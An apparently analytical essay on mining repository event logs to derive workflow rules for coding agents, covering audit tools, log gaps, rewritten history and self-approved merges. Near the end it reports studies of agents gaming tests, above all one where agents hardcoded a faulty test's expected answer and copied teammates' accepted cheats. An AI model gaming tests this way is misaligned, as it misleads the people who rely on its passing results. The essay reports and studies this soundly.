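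Written rules are also convenient for audits. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) describes AgentPex, a Microsoft Research tool that checks an agent's trajectory against rules from its prompt, including rules about order, such as verifying a customer's identity before changing an account. It extracts only rules stated directly in the prompt and leaves the list for a rule type empty if there are none. Sharma and colleagues tested it on customer-service conversations, not software work. Of 58 conversations in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an older model, got a perfect result, 48 contained at least one procedural violation.

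### Many ordering rules are now in writing

People have had little reason to write down routines that colleagues pick up by watching each other, but using agents gives them one. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, a system for recurring tasks such as investigating failed tests, a developer writes a file with settings at the top and instructions in plain language below. GitHub then runs an agent on a schedule or when a certain event occurs.

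Khelifi, Oukhay and colleagues (2026), in *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows*, collected 1,248 of these files from 276 repositories and labelled the instructions in a random sample. Of the 288 files they could label, 88.2% included a prerequisite or a required order of steps. In one file, for example, the agent must check the CI status before updating its copy of the code. 87.2% of the files included instructions for particular conditions, such as when a step fails.

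So a team that uses such workflows may already have many ordering rules in a form an agent can read, and mining the log to rediscover them would waste effort. But most of these files describe the steps of one task for one agent, and a numbered list is enough for a file to count toward the 88.2%. The files may not include the rules that developers apply to each other, such as who must approve what. Khelifi and colleagues also studied what people wrote, not whether the agents complied.

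Some rules in these files hold even if the agent ignores the written instructions. In one workflow for ASP.NET Core, Microsoft's web framework, the instructions allow the agent at most one comment, and a setting at the top of the file enforces that limit. Khelifi and colleagues recommend using settings for firm limits and prose for matters that need judgement.

They also describe how a new rule came about in the repository for .NET, Microsoft's software platform. An agent tried to change a platform-specific cryptography test, and the project rejected the change. Another automated workflow, which reviews feedback on the agents' work, proposed a rule that such cases go to the people responsible for that code. The project adopted the rule through a reviewed pull request.

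The evidence here came from the project's history, but it was a single rejection rather than a frequency. The rejection was informative because it was a reaction to unwanted behaviour, and such reactions are the main evidence for a workflow norm. Because the rule then went through review, it had people who had agreed to it and could later change it, which a mined rule lacks.

### The miners' reply

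Advocates of mining can accept the points above about authority and still object that the written rules are incomplete. About a quarter of the guides that Elazhary and colleagues read prescribed no workflow at all. RepoNorm itself infers conventions from code because documents don't contain them all. He and colleagues describe one convention in Tiktoken, a library that splits text into units for language models. The evidence for it was in the existing code, which repairs a certain kind of malformed text, and in a comment that explains why. An agent added a new way of splitting text without the repair, and its code still passed all 18 functional checks.

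Dang and colleagues also excluded from their benchmark rules that no program could check because, as they put it, "the standard lives in the reviewer rather than in the documentation". Past reviews are an obvious place to look for such standards, and they mention two benchmarks, SWE-Gate and SWE-Shield, with 303 and 1,787 criteria derived from code reviews. But those criteria are for judging the quality of the finished change, and they come from what reviewers wrote. An event log that records only "request change", with a name and a time, would not show what standard the reviewer applied.

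Written rules also go out of date. He and colleagues warn that changes to a repository can make RepoNorm's collection stale. Khelifi and colleagues followed 348 workflow files that had at least 120 days between their first and last recorded changes, and developers were still updating 78.2% of them in the fourth month. Because the researchers selected files with a long record of changes, the result shows that written instructions need upkeep but not how many teams neglect it. A stale rule can be worse than a missing one because it still looks authoritative. Elazhary and colleagues found wide gaps between guides and practice, and Python's written process for changing the language differs from the one its developers follow.

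The fact that a written rule has an author also means less when the rule comes from another repository, because that person may never have worked with the team. Of the 365 projects in which Khelifi and colleagues found agentic workflows, 108 used at least one file from another repository.

Somebody therefore has to discover the unwritten rules, and a log is an easy place to start. The sceptics can accept this, provided that a person decides what to do with each result. PM4AA passes its mined rules to a coding assistant without such a decision. Under the sceptics' approach, the analyst would show Chloe the approval rule and the two merges that broke it. She might recognise one as a routine update by the version bot and the other as a mistake that Ben later reverted. She could then add a sentence to the guide: "Get an approval before merging, except for automatic version updates." The agent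 would follow Chloe's sentence from then on, regardless of the mined rule's confidence of 0.95.

This division of work uses mining to find patterns that people have stopped noticing, which it does well. It also keeps the number of decisions manageable if the analyst removes trivial rules first and shows Chloe ten candidates instead of three hundred. But Chloe may approve a plausible rule without much thought. Looking at the exceptions makes that less likely, because she has to decide whether each one was a fault. She can do so only if she remembers what happened or the records explain it.

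## Do the logs record enough of the work?

The records are often not enough to explain what happened. *The Secret Life of Bugs* (Aranda and Venolia, 2009) reconstructed the histories of ten recently closed bugs at Microsoft. The researchers started with the bug database, added emails and other electronic records, read everything to work out what was connected, and then interviewed 26 people. At each stage, they counted the events they knew about.

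| Evidence | Events, all ten bugs | Events, most eventful bug |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bug database | 103 | 17 |
| plus emails and other electronic records | 315 | 78 |
| plus a person's reading of that evidence | 519 | 149 |
| plus interviews | 617 | 220 |

The bug database held about a sixth of the events, and it was wrong or misleading for seven of the ten bugs. Three complicated bugs account for most of the missing events, and for the remaining bugs the database held nearly half the events. Hosting platforms now record reviews and CI runs automatically, so a modern log probably misses less. But a mined rule can still be wrong if a single step is missing, misplaced or attached to the wrong case.

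### Steps that leave no event

Ben runs the tests on his laptop before every push. His laptop doesn't send these runs to the hosting platform, so the log contains only the CI server's test runs, which start after the push. A miner would find precedence(push commit, run tests) with a confidence of 1. This rule means "don't test until you have pushed", which is the opposite of what Ben does.

Conversations are also missing from the logs. If Chloe reads a change on Ben's screen and tells him it's fine, the log shows a merge without an approval. If they do this for half of their changes, the approval rule has a confidence of 0.5 and most miners would discard it, even though the team reviews every change. Adding emails and chat messages to the log would help only partly. Aranda and Venolia used every electronic record they could find, but their histories still lacked important details for nine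 of the ten bugs.

### Squashed and rewritten commits

Some steps are recorded in the log but later lost from it. Many teams squash-merge, which combines all the commits in a pull request into one commit on the main branch. Suppose Ben commits a failing test on Monday, the fix on Tuesday and a correction requested by Chloe, his reviewer, on Wednesday. She approves, and he squash-merges on Thursday. The main branch now has one commit, dated Thursday, which doesn't show that the test came first. An analyst who combined the main branch with the review records would see Chloe's approval before the only commit, and could wrongly infer the rule "get an approval before you commit".

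Bock, Mockus and Vasilescu (2026), in *The Ground Is Shifting*, searched 341,397 public projects with more than 1,000 commits each. By October 2025, 39% had at least one squash-merged commit, up from 18% in 2016. One such commit was enough for a project to count, so the figure doesn't show how much history the projects lost. In eight popular projects that squash at least some of their pull requests, between 35% and 65% of merged pull requests had more than one commit, so squashing them would remove intermediate steps from the history.

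An analyst can often avoid this loss by taking the commits from GitHub's pull request data, which still lists them separately, instead of from the main branch. Bock and colleagues obtained those counts from the pull request data.

Rewritten history is harder to repair. In *The Promises and Perils of Mining Git* (2009), Bird, Rigby and colleagues warned that developers may reorder, delete or edit commits as they move them between repositories. Developers often do this by rebasing, which replaces a series of commits with new copies. *An Empirical Study on Refactoring-Inducing Pull Requests* (2021) describes a pull request in an Apache project that, after a rebase, no longer led to two commits that had received review comments.

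Rewriting also makes the dates misleading. Git stores an author date, when somebody originally made the change, and a commit date, when somebody applied it to the repository. *The Sound of Silence* (2020), a study of security fixes, notes that rewriting can affect the commit date. Suppose Chloe requests a change on Tuesday and Ben edits Monday's commit instead of adding a new one. Sorting by author date keeps the commit on Monday, so it looks as if Ben ignored the request, while sorting by commit date puts the commit after the request, so it looks as if Chloe requested changes before Ben had written anything.

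*Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues, 2025) measured rewriting by comparing successive copies of 111 million repositories in Software Heritage, a public archive of source code. It found altered histories in 1.1% of all repositories and in 3.3% of those with at least 1,000 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity. These are minimum figures, because the archive copies each repository only occasionally and misses commits that are both added and rewritten between copies. In repositories with at least 100 stars, 56% of the alterations were on pull request branches and only 1.8% on main branches. Main branches are therefore fairly safe to mine, but pull request branches, where the back-and-forth between author and reviewer takes place, are less so.

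### Missing links and mistaken identities

Grouping events by issue depends on developers writing the issue number in each commit message. *Traceability in the Wild* (Rath, Rendall and colleagues, 2018) found that about 48% of commits in six open-source projects had no link to an issue. The share ranged from 4% to 76% across projects, even though the researchers had chosen projects that largely followed the practice. In one case, the link was missing because a developer had left a letter out of the project's name. These figures are old, but *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) still cites an estimate that up to 52.4% of bug-fixing commits lack links.

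Missing links can make a rule look stronger than it is. Suppose Ben's team makes 100 commits, of which 52 cite an issue opened beforehand and 48 are quick fixes with no issue. In a log grouped by issue, precedence(open issue, push commit) has a confidence of 52/52 instead of the true 0.52, because the 48 commits that broke the rule belong to no case and are left out.

Software can guess the missing links, but not reliably. *LinkRank* (Kumar, Mondal et al., 2026) describes a program that ranks the commits most likely to belong to an issue. When the program also had to decide how many commits to select, its average F1 score, which combines the accuracy and completeness of the links, was below 70%. The test was also easier than real use, because every issue had at least one matching commit and the researchers used the dates of the correct commits to choose the candidates. The team's 48 quick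 fixes have no correct link, so any link the program guessed for them would put a commit in the wrong trace.

Errors in identifying developers affect the mined rules about who does what. If Ben commits under his work email and merges through an account under his private one, his changes appear to be merged by someone else. A miner that considers people as well as activities would then find the rule "someone else must merge your change", even though Ben merges his own. Duplicate identities like these probably hid the maintainers' reviews in the Commitizen log.

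*A Global Author-Identity Map for the World of Code* (Mockus, 2026) matched names and emails across 5.9 billion public commits and found that 40% of author identities were duplicates. In 28% of the cases where consecutive commits to a file seemed to come from two people, one person had made both under different identities. These figures are for commits, and approvals may be more reliable because reviewers make them through a platform account.

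Matching accounts too loosely causes the opposite error, merging different people into one. An earlier map of the same data had merged about three million identities this way. If Ben and Chloe both commit from a shared machine under the name "root", a program might merge them, and Chloe's reviews of Ben's work would look like self-approval. Mockus's map found 70% of the true matches in a set that people had checked, and 88% of the matches it made were correct. A small team can do better by asking its members which accounts are theirs.

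### Wrong times

Even a complete log can show events in the wrong order if its systems' clocks disagree. In Maven and Groovy, two of the projects that Rath and colleagues studied, roughly three-quarters of the linked commits were dated after somebody had marked the issue as resolved. Rath and colleagues suggest that the clocks of the issue tracker and Git may have differed. The median delay was five hours in both projects, and in Maven the gap was a constant five or six hours for a decade, which looks more like a time-zone error than a habit. An analyst who noticed this could correct it by shifting one set of times, but would otherwise conclude that developers on these projects close an issue before committing the fix.

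Commits that arrive in batches are another problem. *An Historical Analysis of the SEAndroid Policy Evolution* (2018), a study of Android's security rules, found that more than 1,500 commits appeared on the main branch within a few days, after the August 2017 release of Android Oreo. Developers had written them on a private branch early that year. If an analyst orders the commits by when they reached the main branch, the developers seem to have changed the security rules after the release.

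### Several tasks at once

Developers also switch between tasks, which *Analyzing Side-Tracking of Developers using Object-Centric Process Mining* (Bala, Nguyen and Mendling, 2025) calls side-tracking. The researchers followed one file in Visual Studio Code and found that its main author had stopped for a long time before merging the work. The file's own history contained only the gap. All the developer's activity in that period included commits to another branch, mostly to files that handle logins. This plausibly explains the pause, but the researchers didn't ask the developer.

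An analyst could capture such switches by treating each developer's day as a case, but that also creates false rules. Suppose Ben approves Chloe's pull requests every morning and writes his own code in the afternoon. Each day's trace is ⟨approve, push commit⟩, so a miner finds the rule "no commit without an earlier approval", even though the approvals were for Chloe's changes and unrelated to Ben's commits.

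*Multi-Dimensional Process Analysis of Software Development Projects* (Nguyen, Bala and Mendling, 2024) connects commits in two ways. The first connects each commit to the next in time on any branch, which mixes unrelated tasks. The second connects only commits that change the same file, which separates tasks but also splits any task that involves several files.

### The same six events, two opposite rules

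The choice of case can reverse a rule. In an invented example, Ben writes a test for each bug before he fixes it. He adds the first test directly to the main branch. After each fix, he adds the next bug's test, marked as expected to fail, to the same pull request.

| Time | Activity | Issue | Pull request |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mon 10:00 | add test | 31 | – |
| Tue 10:00 | change code | 31 | 41 |
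| Tue 15:00 | add test | 32 | 41 |
| Wed 10:00 | change code | 32 | 42 |
| Wed 15:00 | add test | 33 | 42 |
| Thu 10:00 | change code | 33 | 43 |

Grouping the events by issue gives three identical traces, ⟨add test, change code⟩. Grouping them by pull request instead gives ⟨change code, add test⟩ twice and then ⟨change code⟩, and leaves out Monday's test because it has no pull request.

| Rule | Confidence by issue | Confidence by pull request |
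| --- | --- | --- |
| precedence(add test, change code) | 3/3 = 1 | 0/3 = 0 |
| precedence(change code, add test) | 0/3 = 0 | 2/2 = 1 |

An agent that followed the rule from the pull requests would write its tests last, while one that followed the rule from the issues would write them first, as Ben does. More data would not help, because a year of Ben working this way would give the same result.

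An object-centric log keeps both columns, so the analyst can check whether each code change followed a test for the same issue. But someone still has to decide whether "the same issue" is the right condition. That depends on what the test is for, which the log doesn't record.

### Commits and tool calls

Many good habits, such as "reproduce the bug before fixing it", concern work done between commits. When Ana reported the discount-code crash, Ben opened the shop, entered a discount code twice and saw the page fail before he edited the source code. His repository records all of this as one event, "push commit". No choice of case or miner can recover the rule, because the log has no event for reproducing the bug.

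A coding agent working on the same bug might read three files, run a script that triggers the crash, edit one file, run the script again and commit. Its trajectory records each step, so a checker could test precedence(reproduce bug, edit file) if someone had defined which commands count as reproducing a bug. Running a script should count only if it fails with the error that Ana reported.

This difference in detail makes it hard to use developers' logs as a standard for agents. Most of the steps an auditor can see in an agent's trajectory aren't recorded in people's repositories. Rules mined from trajectories would have the right level of detail but would only describe agents' habits. Logs from code editors are the closest human equivalent to trajectories. They can show, as in Caldeira and colleagues' experiment, that a student ran a program before editing it, but not whether the student was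 trying to reproduce a bug.

Outsiders can't always see the trajectories either. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex records its prompts and tool calls and links to them in its pull requests. The link requires a login to OpenAI's servers, so researchers who mine public repositories usually have only the finished change.

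### Agents in the developers' log

Robbes and colleagues focused mainly on detecting agents' work on GitHub. They looked for instruction and configuration files such as CLAUDE.md, agents named as authors or co-authors of commits, branch names that begin with "codex/" or "copilot/", labels on pull requests, and agents' accounts. From these signs, they estimated that 15% to 19% of GitHub projects showed traces of coding agents in October 2025, and they expected the share to keep growing.

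Signs of an agent are easy to miss or remove. More than 40% of the projects with some sign of an agent had none in their commits. Some developers commit the agent's work themselves, and some use instruction files to tell the agent never to sign a commit. About 20% of the projects with instruction or configuration files for agents kept all of them out of the repository. The signs also change as vendors change their products. For example, AGENTS.md was once a sign of Codex but is now a format that many agents share.

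Undetected agents can distort a rule about people. Suppose people wrote 100 of a repository's merged pull requests, and a reviewer commented on 90 of these before the merge. Agents wrote another 50 under their users' names, and a reviewer commented on only 10 of those before the merge. The confidence of the rule "a reviewer comments before the merge" falls from 0.90 to 0.67 (100/150). A miner with a cut-off of 0.85 would drop the rule, though the developers review each other's work as often as before.

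The difference between people and agents in this example is invented, but visible discussion of agents' work seems to be rare. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) examined 364 merged pull requests from agents and found that 79% showed neither a round of feedback nor a commit by a reviewer. One or the other appeared in 29 of the 49 from GitHub's Copilot, but in only 1 of the 167 from Codex. Robbes and colleagues offer a likely reason, which is that Codex tends to refine its work with the user in private, while Copilot does so in the pull request. Someone reading the logs might therefore think Codex's users are careless when they have checked the work elsewhere.

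Robbes and colleagues advise anyone who studies human developers to exclude agents' contributions. An analyst could also use only events from before 2024, when the first coding agents came out. But rules learned from those events may describe people who have left and tools the team has replaced.

### What better records could fix

Advocates of mining have reasonable answers to several of these problems. Object-centric logs help with side-tracking and the choice of case, although they add no missing events. A code editor plug-in can record local test runs and edits. CI systems could keep the results for every version of a commit, including those a developer later rewrites, and test tools on laptops could send their results to the same place. For agents, Robbes and colleagues point to built-in telemetry and to hooks, small programs that run whenever the agent takes a certain kind of action,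 but they warn that collecting such data takes significant work. Developers may also refuse to have every command recorded, and those who agree may not be typical.

A better argument for mining is that some rules can be learned without the missing detail. Approvals, merges and CI runs happen on the hosting platform, which can record each one using its own clock and accounts. The log therefore usually shows the actual order of work for a rule like "no merge without an earlier approval", except when people give approvals in person. But branch protection can enforce these steps, so their order may not reflect a norm. Repository logs are weakest on habits that no gate enforces, such as testing locally or reproducing a bug.

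### Comparing mined rules with observed work

A direct test would be to mine a project's ordinary log and also record the work in much more detail. A few consenting teams would record their work with an editor plug-in for three months. Researchers would also interview the people involved in a random sample of changes soon after each change closed; Aranda and Venolia did so within about two weeks. An analyst with only the ordinary log would mine it and publish the rules and their confidences before anyone looked at the detailed records.

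The researchers would then recalculate each rule's confidence from the detailed records and count the rules that appeared only in those records. If the approval rule scored 0.95 in both, the ordinary log would be good enough for that rule. If it scored 0.50 in the log and 0.95 after the researchers added approvals given in person, an agent built from the log would lack a rule that the team nearly always follows. The researchers should report results separately for steps on the platform and steps on developers' own machines, since the log could be accurate for one and useless for the other.

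People may work more carefully when they know they are being watched. The researchers could check for this by comparing the ordinary log from the three months before the study with the log from the study itself. If developers requested more reviews during the study, the detailed records would describe more careful work than usual, and a difference between the two sets of rules would be harder to attribute to detail missing from the ordinary log.

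## Is common practice acceptable practice?

Better records would show more of what developers did, but not whether they were right to do it. Even if Ben's team logged every local test run and conversation for a year, an analyst would still have to decide which rule breaches were faults and whether the team's usual behaviour was a fault too.

Many mining methods use a numerical threshold to decide whether common practice is acceptable. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Alcaraz, 2026) reviews techniques for learning a group's norms, some of which treat a behaviour as a potential norm once members have repeated it often enough. Process miners do something similar when they keep every rule above a confidence cut-off. This is reasonable if developers usually do what they expect of each other. It goes wrong if they have slipped into a habit that none of them would defend,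 and it can also miss rules that matter only rarely.

### Python's written process and its history

Python's developers propose changes to the language in documents called Python Enhancement Proposals. Each proposal has a status, such as "draft" or "accepted", and a public diagram shows how the status is supposed to change. A successful proposal goes from draft to accepted to final. The history of every proposal is also public, so anyone can compare the diagram with what actually happened.

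In *Process Compliance in Open Source Software Development*, Savarimuthu, Dam and colleagues (2016) made this comparison for all 363 proposals that existed at the end of 2014. Their program searched the successive versions of each document for changes to the status line and joined them into a trace, such as ⟨draft, accepted, final⟩. They then used a process mining tool to draw a diagram of all the traces.

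| | Written process | Observed process |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Different statuses | 8 | 13 |
| Direct moves from one status to another | 9 | 39 |
| Complete paths | 6 | 45 |

Of the 363 proposals, 231 followed one of the six written paths. The other 132 (36%) took 39 different paths, an average of about 3.4 proposals each. Savarimuthu and colleagues conclude that Python's developers did not comply with their own process. They note that an earlier study of proprietary development found a similar figure, 29%.

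Some of these deviations are only differences in wording. The five statuses missing from the written diagram are "incomplete", "complete", "finished", "replaced" and "approved". Savarimuthu and colleagues point out that "complete" and "finished" mean the same as "final", that "incomplete" is close to "draft", and that there is evidence "replaced" was renamed "superseded". A proposal with the trace ⟨draft, accepted, finished⟩ therefore counts as a deviation even though its author took every step in the right order. They don't report how many of the 132 proposals would still deviate from the written paths if these synonyms were merged, so 36% is probably too high an estimate of how often developers did something different.

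Other deviations could be sensible exceptions or lapses, and the two may leave identical traces. Suppose two proposals go directly from draft to final. In one, the developers accepted the idea on the mailing list when the code was already finished, so an editor skipped the accepted status, which would have lasted five minutes. In the other, the author marked the proposal as final before anyone had accepted it. Both traces are ⟨draft, final⟩, and both break the rule precedence(accepted, final). An analyst would have to read the mailing list to find out which one was a lapse.

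The written process isn't a perfect standard either. It includes two moves that never occurred in the history, which Savarimuthu and colleagues suspect are mistakes in the diagram. It also fits some kinds of proposal better than others. The 33 proposals about how developers should work took only 9 paths, while the 285 proposals to change the language took 39. A single simple diagram may never have realistically described the language proposals.

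Savarimuthu and colleagues left the reasons for the deviations to future work, in which they planned to read emails and interview developers. Their study is good evidence that practice differed from the written process, but it can't show whether Python's developers should have changed the practice or the process.

### Two rules in 1,000 merges

Suppose another team uses a platform that lets authors approve their own changes. Of the team's last 1,000 merges, 900 had only the author's approval and the other 100 had only a colleague's. Three of the merges changed the structure of the database, and somebody made a backup before each one. Nobody made a backup at any other time.

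The table shows three rules from this log, with their support under two of the definitions in use.

| Rule | Applies | Holds | Confidence | Support, applicable cases only | Support, inapplicable cases included |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| precedence(approve own change, merge) | 1,000 | 900 | 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| precedence(back up, change database) | 3 | 3 | 1.00 | 0.003 | 1.000 |
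| precedence(change database, back up) | 3 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.000 | 0.997 |

A miner with a cut-off of 0.85 would keep the self-approval rule under any of these measures. An agent built from the rule would approve its own code, and an auditor who used it would receive 100 alerts, one for each merge that a colleague had checked. If the analyst had labelled both kinds of approval "approve", the rule precedence(approve, merge) would have a confidence of 1, and the team would appear very careful even though most merges were self-approved.

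Self-approval may be acceptable for spelling corrections and reckless for payment code. The 900 cases show that it is normal on this team, but a team can get used to a risk just because nothing has gone wrong yet.

The backup rule has the opposite problem. Miners often require a minimum support to filter out rules about rare events. If only applicable cases count, the backup rule has a support of 0.003, so even a low cut-off of 0.05 would remove it. If inapplicable cases count as satisfied, its support is 1, but nearly every other rule passes too. The reverse rule, that a backup may come only after the database change, has a support of 0.997 even though it failed every time it applied.

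The number of such useless rules grows quickly. If a log has 40 activities and 30 of them occur in fewer than 5% of cases, each of those 30 can be the later event in 39 precedence rules. That gives 1,170 rules with support above 0.95, regardless of the order in which developers performed the activities.

If the miner ignored support and used confidence alone, it would be relying on three successes, which are weak evidence. Suppose the team makes a backup before each database change with probability p, independently each time. The chance of three backups in three changes is then p³. Setting p³ = 0.05 gives p = 0.37, so the 95% one-sided lower bound on the team's compliance is 37%. The team would need 29 successes in a row to raise this bound to 90%, which would take nearly 10,000 merges at the current rate.

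The rule about backing up a database matters because a failed change could destroy customers' data. A larger log would give a more precise estimate of how often the team makes backups, but it wouldn't measure that harm. An experienced engineer would probably insist on the rule without having seen any cases.

### Neglected builds and unreviewed merges

The self-approval example is invented, but researchers have found similar habits in real projects. *Investigating the Impact of Continuous Integration Practices on the Productivity and Quality* (2022) cites earlier evidence that many projects with CI follow its practices inconsistently and that infrequent commits are common. *Continuous Integration Theater* (2019) examines how commonly projects leave a build broken for a long time. It warns that maintainers who do this may be ignoring the result and perhaps releasing software with bugs.

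Ordering rules can easily miss this habit. Suppose a team breaks its build on 1 March and repairs it on 22 March. The rule response(fail CI, pass CI) holds because a passing run eventually followed, and it would have a confidence of 1 even if every repair took three weeks. The 2022 study instead measures how long builds stayed broken, using the median for each month. This is more informative, though a median can hide the worst case. If three builds stayed broken for 1, 2 and 21 days, the median is 2 days.

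The analyst could also test a stricter rule, that nobody merges between a failed run and the next passing one. But if developers routinely merge while the build is broken, this rule will have low confidence. The miner will then discard it and keep the lenient rule, even though the stricter rule is the useful one.

Unreviewed merges can be common. Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, examined 2,019 pull requests from 194 users of the coding agent Claude Code, mostly from mid-2026. In 95% of cases, the developer who opened the pull request also merged it, and 90% of the pull requests had no approval from any other account. Across the wider study, the median time from opening a pull request to merging it was less than half an hour. From these records, a miner would extract a very regular process in which developers open a pull request and merge it themselves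 soon afterwards.

Many of these developers may have had no colleague to ask for approval, since they opened about two-thirds of their pull requests in their own repositories. The same sequence of events would be more worrying in a bank's payment system. Hua's sample also deliberately included many pull requests by people with no public role in the repository, so the 90% isn't an estimate for GitHub as a whole.

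*Beneath the Mask* (2025) found much less self-merging in a different set of projects. Of 1,996 people who had opened a pull request, 40 (about 2%) had merged at least one of their own without anyone else reviewing it. This figure counts people rather than pull requests, so it isn't directly comparable with Hua's. One of the 40 accounts was JiaT75, whose owner later placed a backdoor in XZ Utils, a widely used compression library. Many honest maintainers routinely merge their own changes, but an attacker who had gained their trust was able to do so too.

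The measured share of unreviewed work depends on which event the analyst counts. *Understanding Maintenance and Support in a Community-Driven Scientific Workflow Ecosystem* (2026) studied Galaxy, a platform for scientific data analysis. In Galaxy's repositories, 45,226 pull requests had no requested reviewer and 4,544 had one. But a colleague can review a change without a formal request, so some of the 91% with no requested reviewer may still have been reviewed.

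### Habits that agents bring

Logs from 2025 onwards also contain agents' habits, some of which may be worse than the developers' own. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) looks at mocks, which are stand-ins for real components in a test. A test of the web shop's checkout page, for example, might use a fake payment service that always accepts the card. This makes the test fast and predictable, but it will still pass if the real payment service changes and the checkout breaks.

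Hora and Robbes analysed more than 1.2 million commits from 2025 in 2,168 repositories. Of the commits that changed tests, 36% of ag中's commits added mocks, compared with 26% of the others. The gap was slightly smaller, 36% against 28%, in repositories where agents were more active. They did not judge whether individual mocks were excessive, and agents may receive tasks that need more mocks, so the difference alone doesn't prove that agents write worse tests.

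An agent can follow a rule about order without achieving the purpose of the practice. For example, an agent that adds a test before every merge satisfies precedence(add test, merge) even if its tests mock every component that could fail. Hora and Robbes recommend that developers put guidance on mocking in their instruction files. According to research that Voria and colleagues cite, such guidance is much less common than commands for running the tests.

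Agents can also copy each other's shortcuts. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one wrong test that correct code always failed. Vaid told them not to write code to satisfy particular tests, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent could honestly report the faulty test or submit code that failed it, or it could cheat by adding a line that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

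When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, which labelled code "accepted" if it passed the visible tests. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Models differed greatly, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it saw an accepted cheat.

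Rejecting the cheat did not reliably stop later agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. Telling agents that the record only described what teammates had done made little difference. Among agents running GPT-4.1, an older model, 80% copied the accepted cheat with this notice and 86% without it.

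A merged pull request is also a kind of accepted submission. If an agent's shortcut passes CI and a developer merges it, the log records ⟨edit file, pass CI, merge⟩, the same sequence as for honest work. Other agents may find the shortcut in the repository and repeat it, and after some months a miner would count the results as normal practice. Vaid's experiments support the copying but not the rest of this account. Every task was a programming problem with a faulty test, about 80% of the agents used one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

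The result for GPT-4.1 suggests that an agent may follow mined rules even when they are given under the heading "for information only".

### Copying the competent developers

Advocates of mining can reply that they could mine only the work of developers whom the team considers competent. Alcaraz's review calls a similar approach "elitism", because the learner observes only a few trusted members of a group.

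Trusted developers often have permissions that others lack. In *Mining Software Repositories for Social Norms* (2015), Dam, Savarimuthu and colleagues extracted norms from the Python developers' mailing list. One norm allows core developers to submit small fixes without the code review that is otherwise mandatory. An agent that learned from core developers' commits could wrongly conclude that small fixes don't need review, whoever writes them.

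Choosing the competent developers is also hard. Commits are easy to count, but counting them favors people who commit often, and requiring a long period of trust would not have excluded JiaT75. Colleagues' nominations are probably better. Even then, competent people may have little in common: the eight most successful students in Caldeira and colleagues' study had six different ways of working.

An analyst could test the approach by asking developers to nominate colleagues privately, then mining rules separately from the nominees' work and everyone else's. Maintainers would judge the rules without knowing the source of each one. If they endorsed more of the nominees' rules, selection would have helped. If they endorsed both sets equally, the nominees probably have the same habits as everyone else.

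### Weighting by reverts and defects

Another option is to keep a rule only if following it leads to better results. The analyst would compare changes that followed the rule with changes that broke it, by how often developers had to revert them or how many defects they caused. This at least uses evidence about consequences, which a confidence score does not include.

But developers tend to be more careful with risky changes, which can make a good rule look harmful. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 merges in the earlier example changed payment code.

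| | Approved by a colleague | Reverted | Approved by the author | Reverted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Payment code | 80 | 4 (5%) | 20 | 2 (10%) |
| Other changes | 20 | 0 (0%) | 880 | 9 (1%) |
| All changes | 100 | 4 (4%) | 900 | 11 (1.2%) |

Overall, developers reverted changes approved by a colleague more than three times as often as self-approved ones, but within each type of change, a colleague's approval was associated with fewer reverts. An analyst who looked only at the totals would recommend self-approval. Separating the types of change corrects the comparison in this example, but it leaves 4 reverts to compare with 2, too few to support any conclusion.

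Reverts are also an incomplete record of mistakes. Hua counted a pull request as reverted if a later one in the same repository had "revert" in its title and referred to the original within 30 days. That is a sensible method for thousands of pull requests, but it misses a mistake that Ben corrects in his next commit, or a security hole that nobody finds for a year.

Easier measures can be even more misleading. In Galaxy's repositories, developers merged about 86% of pull requests without a requested reviewer and 87% of those with one, but the median time to merge was 0.28 days for the first group and 0.64 days for the second. Judged by merge rate and speed, requesting a reviewer would look like a waste of time. Weighting by outcomes would also undervalue the backup rule. If all three database changes went smoothly, nobody needed the backups, so the team would get no credit for making them.

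A randomised trial would avoid the problem of risky changes. A team could randomly assign low-risk changes to self-approval or a colleague's approval for six months, then count the defects in each group over the following year. Few teams would, or should, agree to do this with payment code or backups.

### Reading objections as signs of a norm

An analyst can look at what happens when someone breaks a rule, instead of how often developers follow it. Dam and colleagues also count a convention as a norm only once a community starts to penalise breaches, perhaps with a critical email, a rejected change or a loss of reputation.

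Many coding conventions never become norms. Savarimuthu and Dam (2014), in *Towards mining norms in open source software repositories*, proposed mining norms from open-source projects and measured compliance in three Java projects. Dam and colleagues later counted violations of 15 common coding conventions in three Java projects and found 10,004 in ArgoUML, 16,172 in JEdit and 147,268 in Glassfish. More than half of those in Glassfish were lines over 80 characters. Developers who tolerate that many long lines evidently don't treat the limit as binding, even though it is in the Java coding standard.

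Dam and colleagues then built a tool that extracted 3,751 norms from 31,574 emails that Python's developers sent between 2011 and 2013. Two of the five norms they print are clearly rules about order. Developers must not discuss a security problem in public until someone has announced a fix through an official channel, and they must freeze part of the code after the release of Python 3.2. Conversations can therefore contain ordering rules with their reasons, which an event log can't provide.

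However, the tool looked for votes and messages of agreement, not for penalties. It found rules that developers had agreed to, but these aren't norms under Dam and colleagues' definition until someone enforces them. The researchers also don't report how many of the 3,751 are correct. Since core members proposed the overwhelming majority, the list may contain little evidence of what other contributors expect.

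In *Externalization of Software Behavior by the Mining of Norms*, Avery, Dam and colleagues (2016) did measure accuracy, using bug reports from two projects. Their program chose the sentence in each report most likely to express an expectation, often one with "should" or "must", and extracted the norm from it. For Apache Ant, a tool for building software, 25 of the 33 extracted norms were correct (76% precision), and for the Eclipse development platform, 9 of 10 were. But the program recovered only about 15% of the norms that people had found in the reports.

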